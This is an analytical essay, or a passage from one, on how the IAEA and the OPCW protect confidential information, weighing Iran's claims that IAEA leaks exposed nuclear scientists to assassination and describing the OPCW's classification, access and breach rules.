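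A wider reading also fits what the Board has to decide. As an example of a proper summary, Iran cited an arrangement under its own agreement that allows the IAEA to publish amounts and types of nuclear material in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this unit is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A stock of 100 kilograms at 60% enrichment is 100 × 0.6² = 36 effective kilograms, and so is a stock of 900 kilograms at 20% (900 × 0.2²). Both stocks count as high enriched uranium, so naming the type would not distinguish them either. But uranium at 60% needs far less further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% typical of weapons, so a Board deciding how urgently to act would want to know which stock the country had.

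The Board requested the 2026 reports on Iran in a November 2025 resolution, which suggests that its majority thought they were necessary. But the Board wanted the reports, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they were necessary. Iran can also argue that the distinction between the Board and the public means little in practice, because the media have often obtained the reports before their official release. If so, a limit that applies only at publication comes too late to protect sensitive details, and the IAEA has to leave them out of the reports.

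That argument is much stronger for names than for uranium, because the Board can usually judge a failed explanation without knowing who gave it but can hardly judge a stockpile without its size and enrichment. "The head of the laser study" would serve the Board nearly as well as the physicist's name. A name might matter if it linked two places, such as a civilian laboratory and a military institute where the same person had worked. Even then, the report could state that one person had worked at both.

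So even the wider reading would keep most names out of reports to the Board, if the drafters included only the names the Board needed. Omitting the physicist's name would keep most readers of the report from learning who she was, though a government that already knew who ran the project could still identify her. The model agreement gives neither her nor her government a right to check the draft.

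## Iranian scientists' names and the IAEA

In November 2011 the IAEA chose to name an Iranian scientist in a report to its Board of Governors. Iran's government was already blaming the agency for the deaths of Iranian scientists, and it has continued to do so through two wars. Over the same period, restricted information about Iran's programme has repeatedly reached the press, but there is much less evidence that any leak led to a killing.

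### The report of November 2011

In a long annex to the report, the IAEA (2011) explained why it suspected Iran of having worked on a nuclear weapon. The text names one Iranian, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA described as executive officer of the AMAD Plan. Under that plan, Iran had allegedly studied high explosives, a uranium compound called green salt and ways to fit a new payload into a missile.

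Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's name was already public. In March 2007 the Security Council had put him on its sanctions list in resolution 1747, describing him as a senior defence scientist and former head of Iran's Physics Research Centre. The Council also noted that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. In its 2011 report, the IAEA said that he now led the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, and that in February 2011 he had moved his "seat of operations" to the Modjeh Site, next to a university in Tehran. His workplace would be more useful to an assassin than his name, but the IAEA had the information from a member government, so at least one state already knew it.

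The IAEA left everyone else in the annex unnamed, but it did not always hide their identities well. It wrote that a foreign expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, had worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly on making nanodiamonds, and had published on explosives research. Very few people can fit that description. It also mentioned two Iranian researchers who had presented papers on fast detonators at two conferences in 2005, and gave their institutions in a footnote. Anyone with the conference programmes could find both names. It identified university researchers who had published on how neutrons move through materials only as groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities. The IAEA had found their papers through open sources, as any intelligence service could.

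Most of the information about people came from governments. More than ten had contributed, and some of what the IAEA received covered the foreign travel of individuals who had allegedly taken part. In 2008 the IAEA showed Iran part of its evidence. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries but confirmed some details in them, including people's names. The IAEA told its members this in its 2011 report without specifying which names, but a government that had supplied a list of suspects could still tell that part of the list was right. Asking a state to confirm a name therefore creates new confidential information, which an inspectorate can partly reveal without publishing any names.

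Some of the report's contents also appeared in Western media before its release on 8 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists'*. In a note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012), Iran complained that an American research institute had put the report and its own calculations online almost as soon as the report came out. Iran concluded that the Director General was giving the institute confidential information. That does not follow, because any government that received the report could have passed it on. The IAEA (2011) also addressed the same text to the Security Council in a document dated 8 November, ten days before the Board lifted its own restriction on the report.

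### Soltanieh's letter

On the day the Board lifted the restriction, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the Director General, Yukiya Amano. He charged that releasing scientists' names had "made them targets for assassination" by terrorist groups, Israel and American intelligence (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). He held Amano responsible for any threat to Iranian citizens' lives. According to The Jerusalem Post, he also accused the agency of giving the report early to the United States, Britain and France, and reserved Iran's right to demand compensation for any damage. He shared the letter with journalists (Ynet News, *Iran*).

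The IAEA declined to comment on whether it had put anyone at risk. Soltanieh had written of "names", but Kreider and Momtaz also found only one name in the report. His claim that the disclosure broke Iran's safeguards agreement was open to dispute. The agreement protects information the IAEA obtains while implementing it, but much of the material on Fakhrizadeh came from other governments' intelligence. Iran could answer that the IAEA had used that intelligence for safeguards, and that where it came from made no difference to Fakhrizadeh.

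Iran's formal note on the report has the same date as Soltanieh's letter. In the note's paragraph on confidentiality, Iran complains about the publication of centrifuge numbers and quantities of nuclear material but does not mention scientists. Iran seems to have kept the charge about lives for the letter, which it meant the press to see. The charge may still be sincere, but a lawyer preparing a claim for compensation would have put it in both documents.

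### The Parastoo theft

A year later somebody did steal personal details from the IAEA. In late November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo, Farsi for "swallow", posted online the contact details of more than 100 scientists who worked with the agency, as DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported. The group presented itself as Iranian, which is weak evidence of who was behind it.

Parastoo wanted the scientists to sign a petition for an open IAEA investigation of Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. The group wrote that if an accident happened there, people who gave the IAEA technical help could count as partners in crime, and that it would publish the whereabouts of every one of them, along with personal and professional details. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, quoted the threat in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012). He knew nobody on the list, so he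 looked up what they did. As far as he could tell, they worked with a unit that maintains atomic and molecular physics databases, mainly for fusion research, and had nothing to do with inspections, weapons or Israel.

The IAEA's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said that the agency deeply regretted the publication of information "stolen from an old server", which it had shut down some time before. Its experts were already working to remove a possible vulnerability in that server before the theft, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). Amano said the hacking had happened several months earlier and that he was confident no sensitive information about inspections had been stolen. Parastoo then released a second batch, saying it did so to prove that it could reach "highly sensitive information". The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*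 reported that the IAEA declined to comment on the second release.

Amano was probably right about the first batch, since one would expect a scientific unit's old machine to hold a list of fusion specialists. But he spoke within days of the posting, while the agency was still investigating. The theft also showed that a hacker could threaten people without access to the safeguards archive, using only a contact list from a disused server, because the list connected named people with the IAEA.

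### The leaks of 2016 and 2020

The next two cases involved secrets about equipment. On 18 July 2016 the Associated Press described a document that appeared to contain Iran's long-term plan for enriching uranium. Under the plan, Iran would start phasing in more advanced centrifuges in 2027, when some limits in its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers were due to expire. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran had told the IAEA about the future of its programme in its declaration under the Additional Protocol. Iran's ambassador had demanded protection for the data a month before the story appeared.

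Iran asked the IAEA to review how it gave "different experts access to the secret information". On 29 July the IAEA said it had written back "rejecting any statement implying that the agency has leaked information" about Iran's declarations. An American spokesman would not say whether the document was authentic, but said the IAEA and the six powers had all reviewed Iran's research and development plan. So at least eight parties, counting Iran, knew what Iran intended, and any of them could have leaked it. The IAEA's denial is therefore plausible, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

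A leak in December 2020 was beyond dispute. On 2 December, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it intended to install three more cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges at its Natanz plant. The IAEA informed its members in a confidential report, and by 4 December Reuters was quoting from it. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the report had reached the media before Board members could find it, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). His Russian counterpart, Mikhail Ulyanov, called it "yet another" leaked report on Iran. He thought stronger confidentiality mechanisms were a good idea but asked whether they would help.

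Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* reported that Gharibabadi promised serious legal action and said Iran had been protesting about such disclosures for more than two decades. It is still unclear who gave Reuters the report. The speed of the leak suggests somebody with direct access to GovAtom, the IAEA's website for member governments, but hundreds of people have that access. The leaked passage was about machines, but the timing made it worse for Iran because the story appeared a week after attackers killed Fakhrizadeh on 27 November.

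### Iran's proposals of February 2021

Iran made its fullest complaint in a letter of 4 February 2021, which the IAEA circulated five days later. Iran recalled that in September 2005 it had asked the IAEA to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities" when deciding what to put in its reports. It also repeated a complaint against Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department. Iran wanted a prompt investigation into whether he had broken his duty of confidentiality, and whether former officials could still use GovAtom.

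The letter does not specify what Heinonen allegedly disclosed. Even a specific allegation would be hard to prove, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a former official commenting on a country's nuclear programme is using published reports, his general expertise or something he read in a confidential file.

Some of Iran's 13 proposals followed from its arguments against detailed reports and publication without its consent, and others would have changed who received the reports. Iran wanted the IAEA to send reports only to members of the Board, to stop relying on GovAtom as its sole channel and to make sure the Security Council kept its copies confidential. It also suggested a commission, modelled on the OPCW's, to monitor how the IAEA protected information, settle disputes and recommend improvements.

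Limiting reports to the Board would sharply reduce the number of readers and make leaks easier to trace. But the governments Iran distrusts most would still see the reports, since the United States, Britain and France normally have seats on the Board. A commission would address a different weakness, that the IAEA otherwise investigates complaints against itself.

In its cover note, the IAEA said only that it was circulating the letter for information. One of the easier proposals, to stamp the reports "confidential", seems not to have been adopted, since the IAEA's report on Iran of 12 November 2025 was still marked "For official use only".

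Iran sent the letter only ten weeks after Fakhrizadeh's death, but the letter does not mention him or any other scientist. It refers once, in general terms, to the protection of "persons", and also to security threats and damage to industry. The letter was the obvious place to present evidence that a leak had led to a scientist's death, and Iran presented none, though a diplomat might have left the killings out to keep a legal complaint sober.

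### From the June 2025 attack to late 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. In the 12-day war that followed, it killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

Iran made several accusations against the IAEA, and each needs different evidence. According to RT's *Iran blames IAEA chief’s ‘betrayal’ for strikes on nuclear sites*, the foreign ministry accused Director General Rafael Grossi of writing a "biased report" that the United States and three European countries had used to pass a resolution against Iran. On this account, the IAEA helped to justify the attack. This accusation does not require a leak, because the report was meant for the Board.

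Just before the attack, Iranian media had made a more serious charge, reporting that documents captured from Israel showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of Iranian scientists who were later assassinated. Iran chose what to show from those documents, so they would need independent examination before they could count as proof. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reported that in September 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, described a larger haul, including photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and alleged that Israel had spied on the IAEA. If it did, Israel could have taken information from the agency without anyone there handing it over, and better confidentiality rules would not have stopped it.

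Khatib also said that the files gave the names, addresses and professional connections of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, which is more detail than any safeguards declaration requires. Iran, which had accused the IAEA of endangering scientists by releasing names, was now claiming to hold the same kind of information about Israel's experts.

In November 2025 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the first site Israel had struck made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, and that "information about this location was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*. This cannot be literally true, because Iran and the people who worked there knew the location too. Israeli intelligence could have learned it from any of them, or from satellite pictures. Grossi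 said it was ridiculous to accuse his agency of feeding Israel information. He said that the attacked sites were publicly known and that repeating lies did not make them true, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The accusations continued after the United States and Israel began a second war on Iran on 28 February 2026. On 8 September Iran said that earlier breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had exposed information later used to sabotage safeguarded facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Three days later foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that Grossi had made the IAEA a link in the chain between technical reporting and war, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД Ирана рассказали, во что Гросси превратил МАГАТЭ* (2026). Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026)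 reported that he also objected to governments using IAEA reports to build legal cases against other states. On 16 September Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for the atomic energy organisation, said Iran did not trust Grossi and accused him of putting political calculations before professional work, according to Haberler's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu, UAEA Başkanı Grossi'yi "siyasi" davranmakla suçladı* (2026).

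Eslami went further in November, telling the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). In his reported remarks, Eslami did not specify what information Grossi had allegedly passed on, or to whom. Grossi had denied much the same charge a year earlier.

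### Did a leak lead to a killing?

To prove that a leak led to a death, Iran would need to show that the IAEA held the person's name, that the name got out through the agency, and that the killers used it. The early leak of the 2011 report, the Parastoo theft and the December 2020 leak are established. In 2016 journalists obtained what appears to be a genuine Iranian plan from an unknown source. It is only alleged that inspectors passed information directly to assassins, Amano to three Western governments, and Grossi to Iran's enemies. Of the established leaks, only the 2011 leak is known to have involved a document naming an Iranian scientist, and the Security Council had published his name four years earlier.

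That report came too late to have caused the earlier deaths. Kreider and Momtaz counted four scientists who had died since 2007 and a fifth who had barely survived a car bomb. The first, Ardeshir Hassanpour, died in 2007, and it is disputed whether he was killed. Iranian authorities attributed his death to a gas leak, while a private American intelligence firm reported that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed him.

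In January 2010 a remotely detonated bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Ali Mohammadi, a physicist. That November a bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University. Both men had public academic careers and had taken part in SESAME, a research centre in Jordan whose members include Iran and Israel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad later claimed that Iranian investigations had found that the IAEA gave scientists' names to "the Zionists", who then assassinated the scientists. According to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*, he said this before the November 2011 report came out, so he must have meant some other disclosure. The article mentions no document that supports his claim. It is not known whether the IAEA had a file on either man, but Israel could have found both men without one.

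Abbasi-Davani was wounded in a separate attack on the day Shahriari died. He had been on the Security Council's public sanctions list since 2007, three years before the attack, in an entry that described him as working closely with Fakhrizadeh. He later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, and by 2025 Israel did not need an inspector's notes to identify him. His case supports the narrower complaint that UN sanctions lists identify targets, but it does not show that the attackers used the list to find him.

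Two gunmen on a motorcycle shot and killed Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten in Tehran in July 2011. It is not known how they chose him, and accounts of his work conflict. According to an unconfirmed report in an Israeli intelligence publication, he was working on a nuclear detonator, but Radio Zamaneh described him as an electronics student with no part in the nuclear programme. If he was only a student, the IAEA had little reason to know about him. If he did work on detonators, an intelligence service could have learned it from a colleague or an intercepted call rather than from the IAEA.

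Iran made its most specific charge after a motorcyclist killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan with a magnetic bomb in Tehran on 11 January 2012. Ahmadi Roshan was a marketing deputy at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to ISNA's *Iran calls for IAEA to condemn scientists' killing* (2012). Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. He said he strongly suspected that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews with scientists, RFE/RL reported. A foreign ministry spokesman claimed outright that inspectors had "given their names to the terrorist groups", in a statement quoted in emptywheel's *Once Again, Iran Protests IAEA Leaks* (2014).

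Tudor replied for the IAEA: "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* carried both her answer and Al Habib's charge. The two accounts may be compatible, because inspectors visited Natanz often and could have met a commercial manager there without the IAEA recording his name. Tudor could check a database, but hardly every inspector's notebook or memory. Ahmadi Roshan was not on the sanctions list, so that part of Al Habib's theory does not fit him.

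On 17 January 2012, Soltanieh also wrote to the chairman of the Board about the killing. In the letter, reproduced in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), he asked member states to take concrete measures to prevent attacks on scientists, but he did not accuse the IAEA of a leak. As in 2021, the formal letter was more cautious than Iranian officials' statements elsewhere.

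Fakhrizadeh is the only one of these men whose name appeared in both the sanctions list and the 2011 report before his death. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also named him on television in 2018 and told viewers to remember the name. Fakhrizadeh died more than nine years after the IAEA's report, when the address in it was probably of little use. Publishing his position may have put him in somewhat more danger, but Israel plainly knew about him from other sources. The deaths of the scientists in June 2025 are also hard to attribute to IAEA disclosures, because Israel would not have learned where to find them from a safeguards report.

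Even a long list of victims known to the IAEA would be weak evidence that the agency leaked their names. Inspectors and assassins both look for the people whose knowledge matters most to the programme, so many of the dead would appear in the agency's files even if nothing had leaked. A better test would take scientists of similar importance and compare how often those known to the IAEA were killed with how often the others were. Nobody outside the IAEA and the governments concerned has the records for that comparison.

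Some leaks would also leave no public trace. An inspector could have given his own government a name in conversation, as UNSCOM's experts routinely did, and a hacker could have copied a file without posting it. The IAEA's denials do not rule out either possibility. Records of who opened a particular scientist's file, and when, might at least support or weaken Iran's charge in that case. The commission that Iran proposed in 2021 could have asked for those records.

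## The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex and how the OPCW applies it

The OPCW has a commission like the one Iran proposed for the IAEA, and OPCW rules also require a record of who opens each confidential file. The commission comes from the Confidentiality Annex, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so all member states (193 at the end of 2024) have accepted it. The record-keeping rule comes from the longer Policy on Confidentiality, which the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, can change without amending the treaty. The Conference last amended the policy in November 2017, and the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) still cites that version.

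The Director-General, who runs the Technical Secretariat, is primarily responsible for keeping information confidential. The Director-General answers to the Conference and to the Executive Council, an elected body of 41 governments.

### Two tests and three levels

Under the Confidentiality Annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. It is also confidential if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state concerned or to the mechanisms for carrying out the Convention.

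The treaty's wording of the second test mentions only harm to the state and the Convention, though the policy tells the Director-General to weigh harm to a state's nationals. If a leak would endanger a chemist and nobody else, the Director-General would have to argue that harming a citizen harms the state, or that other plants would stop cooperating with inspectors once they heard of the leak. Both arguments are reasonable. The chemist's government can avoid the problem by designating the information as confidential itself, without giving a reason.

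Confidential information then receives one of three levels, which the OPCW's policy defines by the harm that disclosure would do.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a firm, a government body or a national of a member state | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
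| OPCW Protected | Possible substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports, agreements on how to inspect a particular plant, unpublished production technology |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage to the Convention or its aims, or serious damage to the same interests "from the point of view of national security or commercial secrecy" | Samples and their analysis, photographs of a site, process diagrams, detailed customer lists |

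Harm to "a national of a State Party" counts at every classification level, but at the top level, Highly Protected, it counts only if it bears on national security or commercial secrecy. A weapons specialist whom a foreign intelligence service might kidnap easily meets that condition. Information about a pesticide plant chemist who might receive death threats from a local campaign has a good claim to be classified as Protected, but it fits Highly Protected poorly, however serious the threats.

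The policy's examples don't include staff lists or people's names, so in practice a name will usually take the classification level of the document it appears in. The policy lists states' yearly declarations as examples at all three levels because each state decides how sensitive its own declaration is.

### Who sets and removes a classification

A state chooses the classification level for the information it supplies. If unmarked information looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state. An OPCW employee who writes a document also gives it a provisional level, and the Director-General or a delegate then decides the level. The document must normally be classified at least as high as its most sensitive source.

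Any state that supplied or received an item can ask for a different classification level, and so can senior OPCW staff, if they have a clear operational need. But the OPCW cannot lower or remove the classification of information that a state supplied without that state's written consent, even when the information appears in a document that the OPCW wrote. The IAEA's rules do not protect information in this way when it is repeated in another document.

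A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. Removing the classification does not make the information public, because release needs separate approval. Even unclassified information has some protection. In a supplement to its declarations handbook, the OPCW (2008) told national officials that its staff strictly control unclassified material and that nothing from a member state goes to the public without that state's consent.

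Wherever the rules require consent, it is the government's. Under the Annex, the OPCW may release any information if the state it refers to expressly agrees, so a government could allow the OPCW to publish a chemist's name without asking her. The OPCW's own employees have a little more protection. The policy lets the Director-General publish factual information about the organisation, but not if it concerns personnel matters or staff privacy. The policy has no similar clause for people who work at inspected plants.

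### Who may read a file

Every job at the OPCW has a written description that specifies what confidential information its holder needs. Whoever grants access to Protected or Highly Protected material must be able to identify a particular professional duty that justifies it, and access to Highly Protected material also requires written permission in each case. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement, and managers must consider each employee's record on confidentiality when they assess performance.

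The OPCW also keeps a register of employees who regularly see confidential information about each state. It must tell the state concerned at least 30 days before giving an employee access. The state has time to complain, but neither the Annex nor the policy lets it veto an analyst in The Hague. The Convention does, however, let states refuse inspectors whom the OPCW proposes to designate.

The OPCW should record who has seen each confidential item, with the date and time, and regularly audit the records of access to computer files. Copying a Highly Protected document requires a standing order or the registered consent of a senior colleague, and each copy has a number.

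An investigator would need records like these to test an accusation such as Iran's against the IAEA. The records could show that a suspect had opened a file, but not that he had photographed the screen or memorised a name. They track files, not the people named in them, so the investigator would first have to find every file that mentioned the victim.

System administrators are a harder problem because they can often bypass controls that bind everyone else. The OPCW (2025) said in its annual report for 2024 that it had introduced a tool to manage and monitor privileged accounts on a need-to-know basis. These accounts have wider powers than an ordinary user's, and the tool's introduction suggests that the OPCW controlled them less tightly before.

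The records also show which governments received a document, but not what happened to it afterwards. The policy lets the OPCW ask a government how it handled the information and for the names of the people who received it. That is a stronger right than the IAEA seems to have over readers of its reports, although the OPCW depends on the government to answer truthfully. According to the OPCW, incidents of member states mishandling confidential information fell from 25 to 10 in 2024, after it trained their officials. These figures include only incidents the OPCW found out about, and a careless ministry may not notice or report its own mistakes.

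### What inspectors can ask and take away

The Confidentiality Annex allows sensitive photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant to be kept there under lock and key. If such papers never leave the site and few people can see them, the OPCW does not classify them, but inspectors must treat them as Highly Protected while using them. "Other documents" is broad enough to include a staff list. The IAEA's equivalent covers only design information, so the OPCW's rule would be the better model for a personnel declaration that stays in the country.

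At the end of the visit, inspectors give the state a list and copies of what they have gathered, and the OPCW presumes that anything missing from the list is irrelevant. Inspectors need the state's consent to take away anything that the state regards as confidential and has not received a copy of.

If inspectors accidentally collect irrelevant sensitive information, despite the ban on recording it, they may not share it even with each other, and they must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. The policy applies this rule even to dust, since traces of a chemical on a sleeve could reveal a production secret, so it provides for inspectors to change their clothes or leave behind a contaminated part of an instrument. The same rule would let a state insist that inspectors delete a photograph showing the faces of a maintenance crew, unless the team still considered the photograph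 relevant after full consultation.

Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors interview any of a plant's staff to establish relevant facts, but representatives of the inspected state must be present. The state can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team puts the question to the state in writing, and the state replies. If the state refuses to allow an interview or an answer, the inspectors can note this in their report, along with any explanation the state gives.

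These rules protect trade secrets well, but they don't protect the chemist from her own government, which hears every word and can replace her answer with its own. An employee who knows the declaration is false would be taking a great risk by contradicting it. UNMOVIC asked for private interviews in Iraq to avoid this problem. But a witness can also confirm that an employee revealed no secrets, which may be why some Iraqis insisted on having one.

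One member state can demand a challenge inspection at a site in another. If the inspected state agrees, the requesting government can send an observer, who may see some confidential information. The requesting government must bind the observer to the OPCW's rules and have penalties available for breaking them, but this offers little reassurance to an employee who fears that government.

The confidentiality rules for inspections also apply, with the necessary changes, to other missions, including fact-finding missions such as the disputed one to Douma, Syria. According to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), OPCW teams in Syria had visited more than 20 locations, collected over 6,000 documents and interviewed former chemical weapons experts since March 2025.

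Those experts face greater risks than most plant chemists: prosecution for what they did, revenge from victims, or pressure from former colleagues to keep quiet. The government they worked for has also been replaced, and its successor now decides how to classify the information Syria supplies. The OPCW's system depends on states looking after their own nationals, which is a weak assumption after a change of regime.

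### What every government receives

The Confidentiality Annex requires some data to go to all member states whatever its classification: initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the Convention requires states to receive. Each state has given up chemical weapons on the understanding that the others will do the same, so each is entitled to check for itself rather than rely only on the Secretariat. A state can mark its declaration Highly Protected, which determines how carefully the others must handle it, but cannot stop them from receiving it.

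The OPCW used to hand over such documents in person. Under its 2008 instructions, a diplomat made an appointment at headquarters and showed an identity card to two employees. If a document's title was confidential, the fax inviting the diplomat to collect it mentioned only "a document".

Governments can now use the Secure Information Exchange System, which encrypts files for the authorised recipient and logs every action. This gives a better record of who downloaded what, but a decrypted file is much easier to copy than a paper one. By 21 April 2026, 69 states had registered and 137 people were authorised to use it, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026).

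The OPCW distributes redacted declarations twice a year. In 2025 it sent them electronically to 35 states, and others may have collected theirs by hand.

The OPCW does not explain in its two updates what it removes from these declarations, so it is unclear whether it removes the names of contact persons. It has good reason to, because the Annex requires it to circulate the data that governments need to be assured of each other's compliance, and they are unlikely to need a plant manager's telephone number for that. However, the same paragraph of the Annex lists the declarations without making an exception for names, so a government could demand the full text. If the names stay in, at least 35 governments received them in 2025 without any breach of the rules.

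The exchange system has also created a new list of people, because each state that registers gives the OPCW the name, job title, telephone number and email address of up to four officials. The list contains no chemists, but a hacker who stole it would know whom to target in each government to reach the declarations.

### The breach procedure

The Director-General must open an investigation if a member state alleges a breach, or if facts support a reasonable belief that somebody has violated the rules. Creating a clear risk of disclosure is itself a violation, so an inspector who leaves a classified laptop on a train has committed one even if nobody opens it.

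The procedure in the OPCW's policy starts with a preliminary review. The Director-General can close the case if the evidence, even if true, could not persuade a reasonable person that there had been a violation. Otherwise the investigators examine records, interview staff in confidence and consult the governments concerned. If the breach affects a state's interests, the Director-General must notify the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. During the investigation, the Director-General can restrict a suspected employee's access to information, stop their pay or suspend them.

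An investigation that takes longer than three months requires a progress report. The final report comes in two versions. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including any employee under suspicion and the state that complained. Any member state can ask for the other version, which leaves out the confidential details. Where possible, both should propose improvements to the rules. If the investigation finds no breach, the report should include a statement exonerating the accused employee or state.

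A person whose name leaked is not a listed recipient of either version, so she would have to rely on her government to tell her what happened.

Serving employees face discipline under the staff rules. The OPCW can censure former employees in writing, refuse to rehire them, or take away financial entitlements. The policy gives the example of money in the OPCW's own Provident Fund. But the OPCW arranged to join the United Nations pension fund from January 2025. It does not control that fund, so the threat of losing entitlements may deter future employees less.

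The most serious step is to waive an official's immunity from national courts. International officials normally have this immunity for what they do in their jobs, and former officials may keep it. The Director-General can waive it after a serious breach if the investigation has established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage. A member state with jurisdiction should then prosecute or bring other proceedings, but it can do so only if its law covers the offence. If the person lives in a country outside the Convention, such as Egypt or Israel, the Director-General can only seek permission to encourage that government to act.

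The OPCW has even less power over a government that leaks confidential information. The government must explain how it handled the information and take appropriate legal action, and the Director-General can bring the matter to the Executive Council. But the policy sets no penalty for the state, and it leaves the prosecution of officials who leak to their own government.

The Confidentiality Annex also provides that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. If a breach exposes a company's trade secret or forces a family to move house, they cannot rely on the Annex to claim compensation from the OPCW.

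### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. Otherwise, only the Director-General would judge the conduct of the Secretariat's own staff. The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them and the Conference appoints them to two-year terms, but they serve in a personal capacity and may hold no other office in the OPCW. One member serving until April 2027, Hadi Farajvand, is Iranian, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), so Iran has had a close view of the commission, which it would like the IAEA to copy.

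The commission can hear disputes over a breach that involves both a state and the OPCW, disputes that the Conference refers to it, and disputes between two states that both choose to use it. It tries mediation first, normally through a committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations.

The Confidentiality Commission can make a binding decision only when two states have agreed to arbitration. The OPCW's confidentiality policy does not provide for binding arbitration between a state and the OPCW, so a government that accuses the Secretariat of leaking can obtain only an independent, non-binding opinion. The commission has no express power to search an office or compel a witness, and individuals cannot bring cases.

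The Confidentiality Commission seems never to have decided a dispute. In May 2016 the OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the commission to resolve one since its establishment in 1997. In May 2024 its members were still practising on an invented case, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* web page lists mostly procedural rules and early meeting reports, and no rulings. That list is incomplete, and the commission could have settled a dispute quietly after 2016. But it has to tell the Conference every year how many disputes it has resolved, so a case would be hard to hide from the member states.

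The lack of cases may mean that serious breaches are rare, that the Director-General's investigations have satisfied the states that complained, or that governments see little point in taking the OPCW to a body that cannot bind it. The record does not show which explanation is right, and it offers little evidence that Iran's proposal would remedy leaks. A similar commission in Vienna might still be useful if it could demand access records, but Iran would have to add that power to the OPCW's model.

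### One chemist's name

Suppose inspectors visit a plant that makes thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and mustard gas. The plant's records show three tonnes less production than it declared. The production chemist, accompanied by a government official, explains that a faulty batch went to an incinerator. An inspector writes down her name, job and explanation.

The inspector should first ask whether he needs the chemist's name. Her explanation is plainly relevant, but "the production chemist" may be enough to identify its source, and the incinerator's records would be better evidence than anyone's account. If he doesn't need her name, he should not record it, or at least should not take it off the site. The policy does not specify whether an inspection report should name the people interviewed, so the choice is largely up to the team.

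If the inspector does keep her name, it first appears in his notes and in the copy that the state receives. Her government can classify it immediately. If the government does not, the inspector must treat the name as Highly Protected if it is sensitive, until the government specifies otherwise. Inspection reports are normally Protected, but a document takes the level of its most sensitive part, so a single Highly Protected name could raise the whole report to that level. The team can, however, mark paragraphs separately or put the sensitive material in an annex.

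The chemist's name also undermines the codes that the OPCW uses to hide which plant a document describes, because anyone who sees her name can look up where she works. The Annex requires the OPCW to avoid directly identifying a plant as far as effective verification allows. This is a second reason to leave her name out, and it may matter more to her employer than to her.

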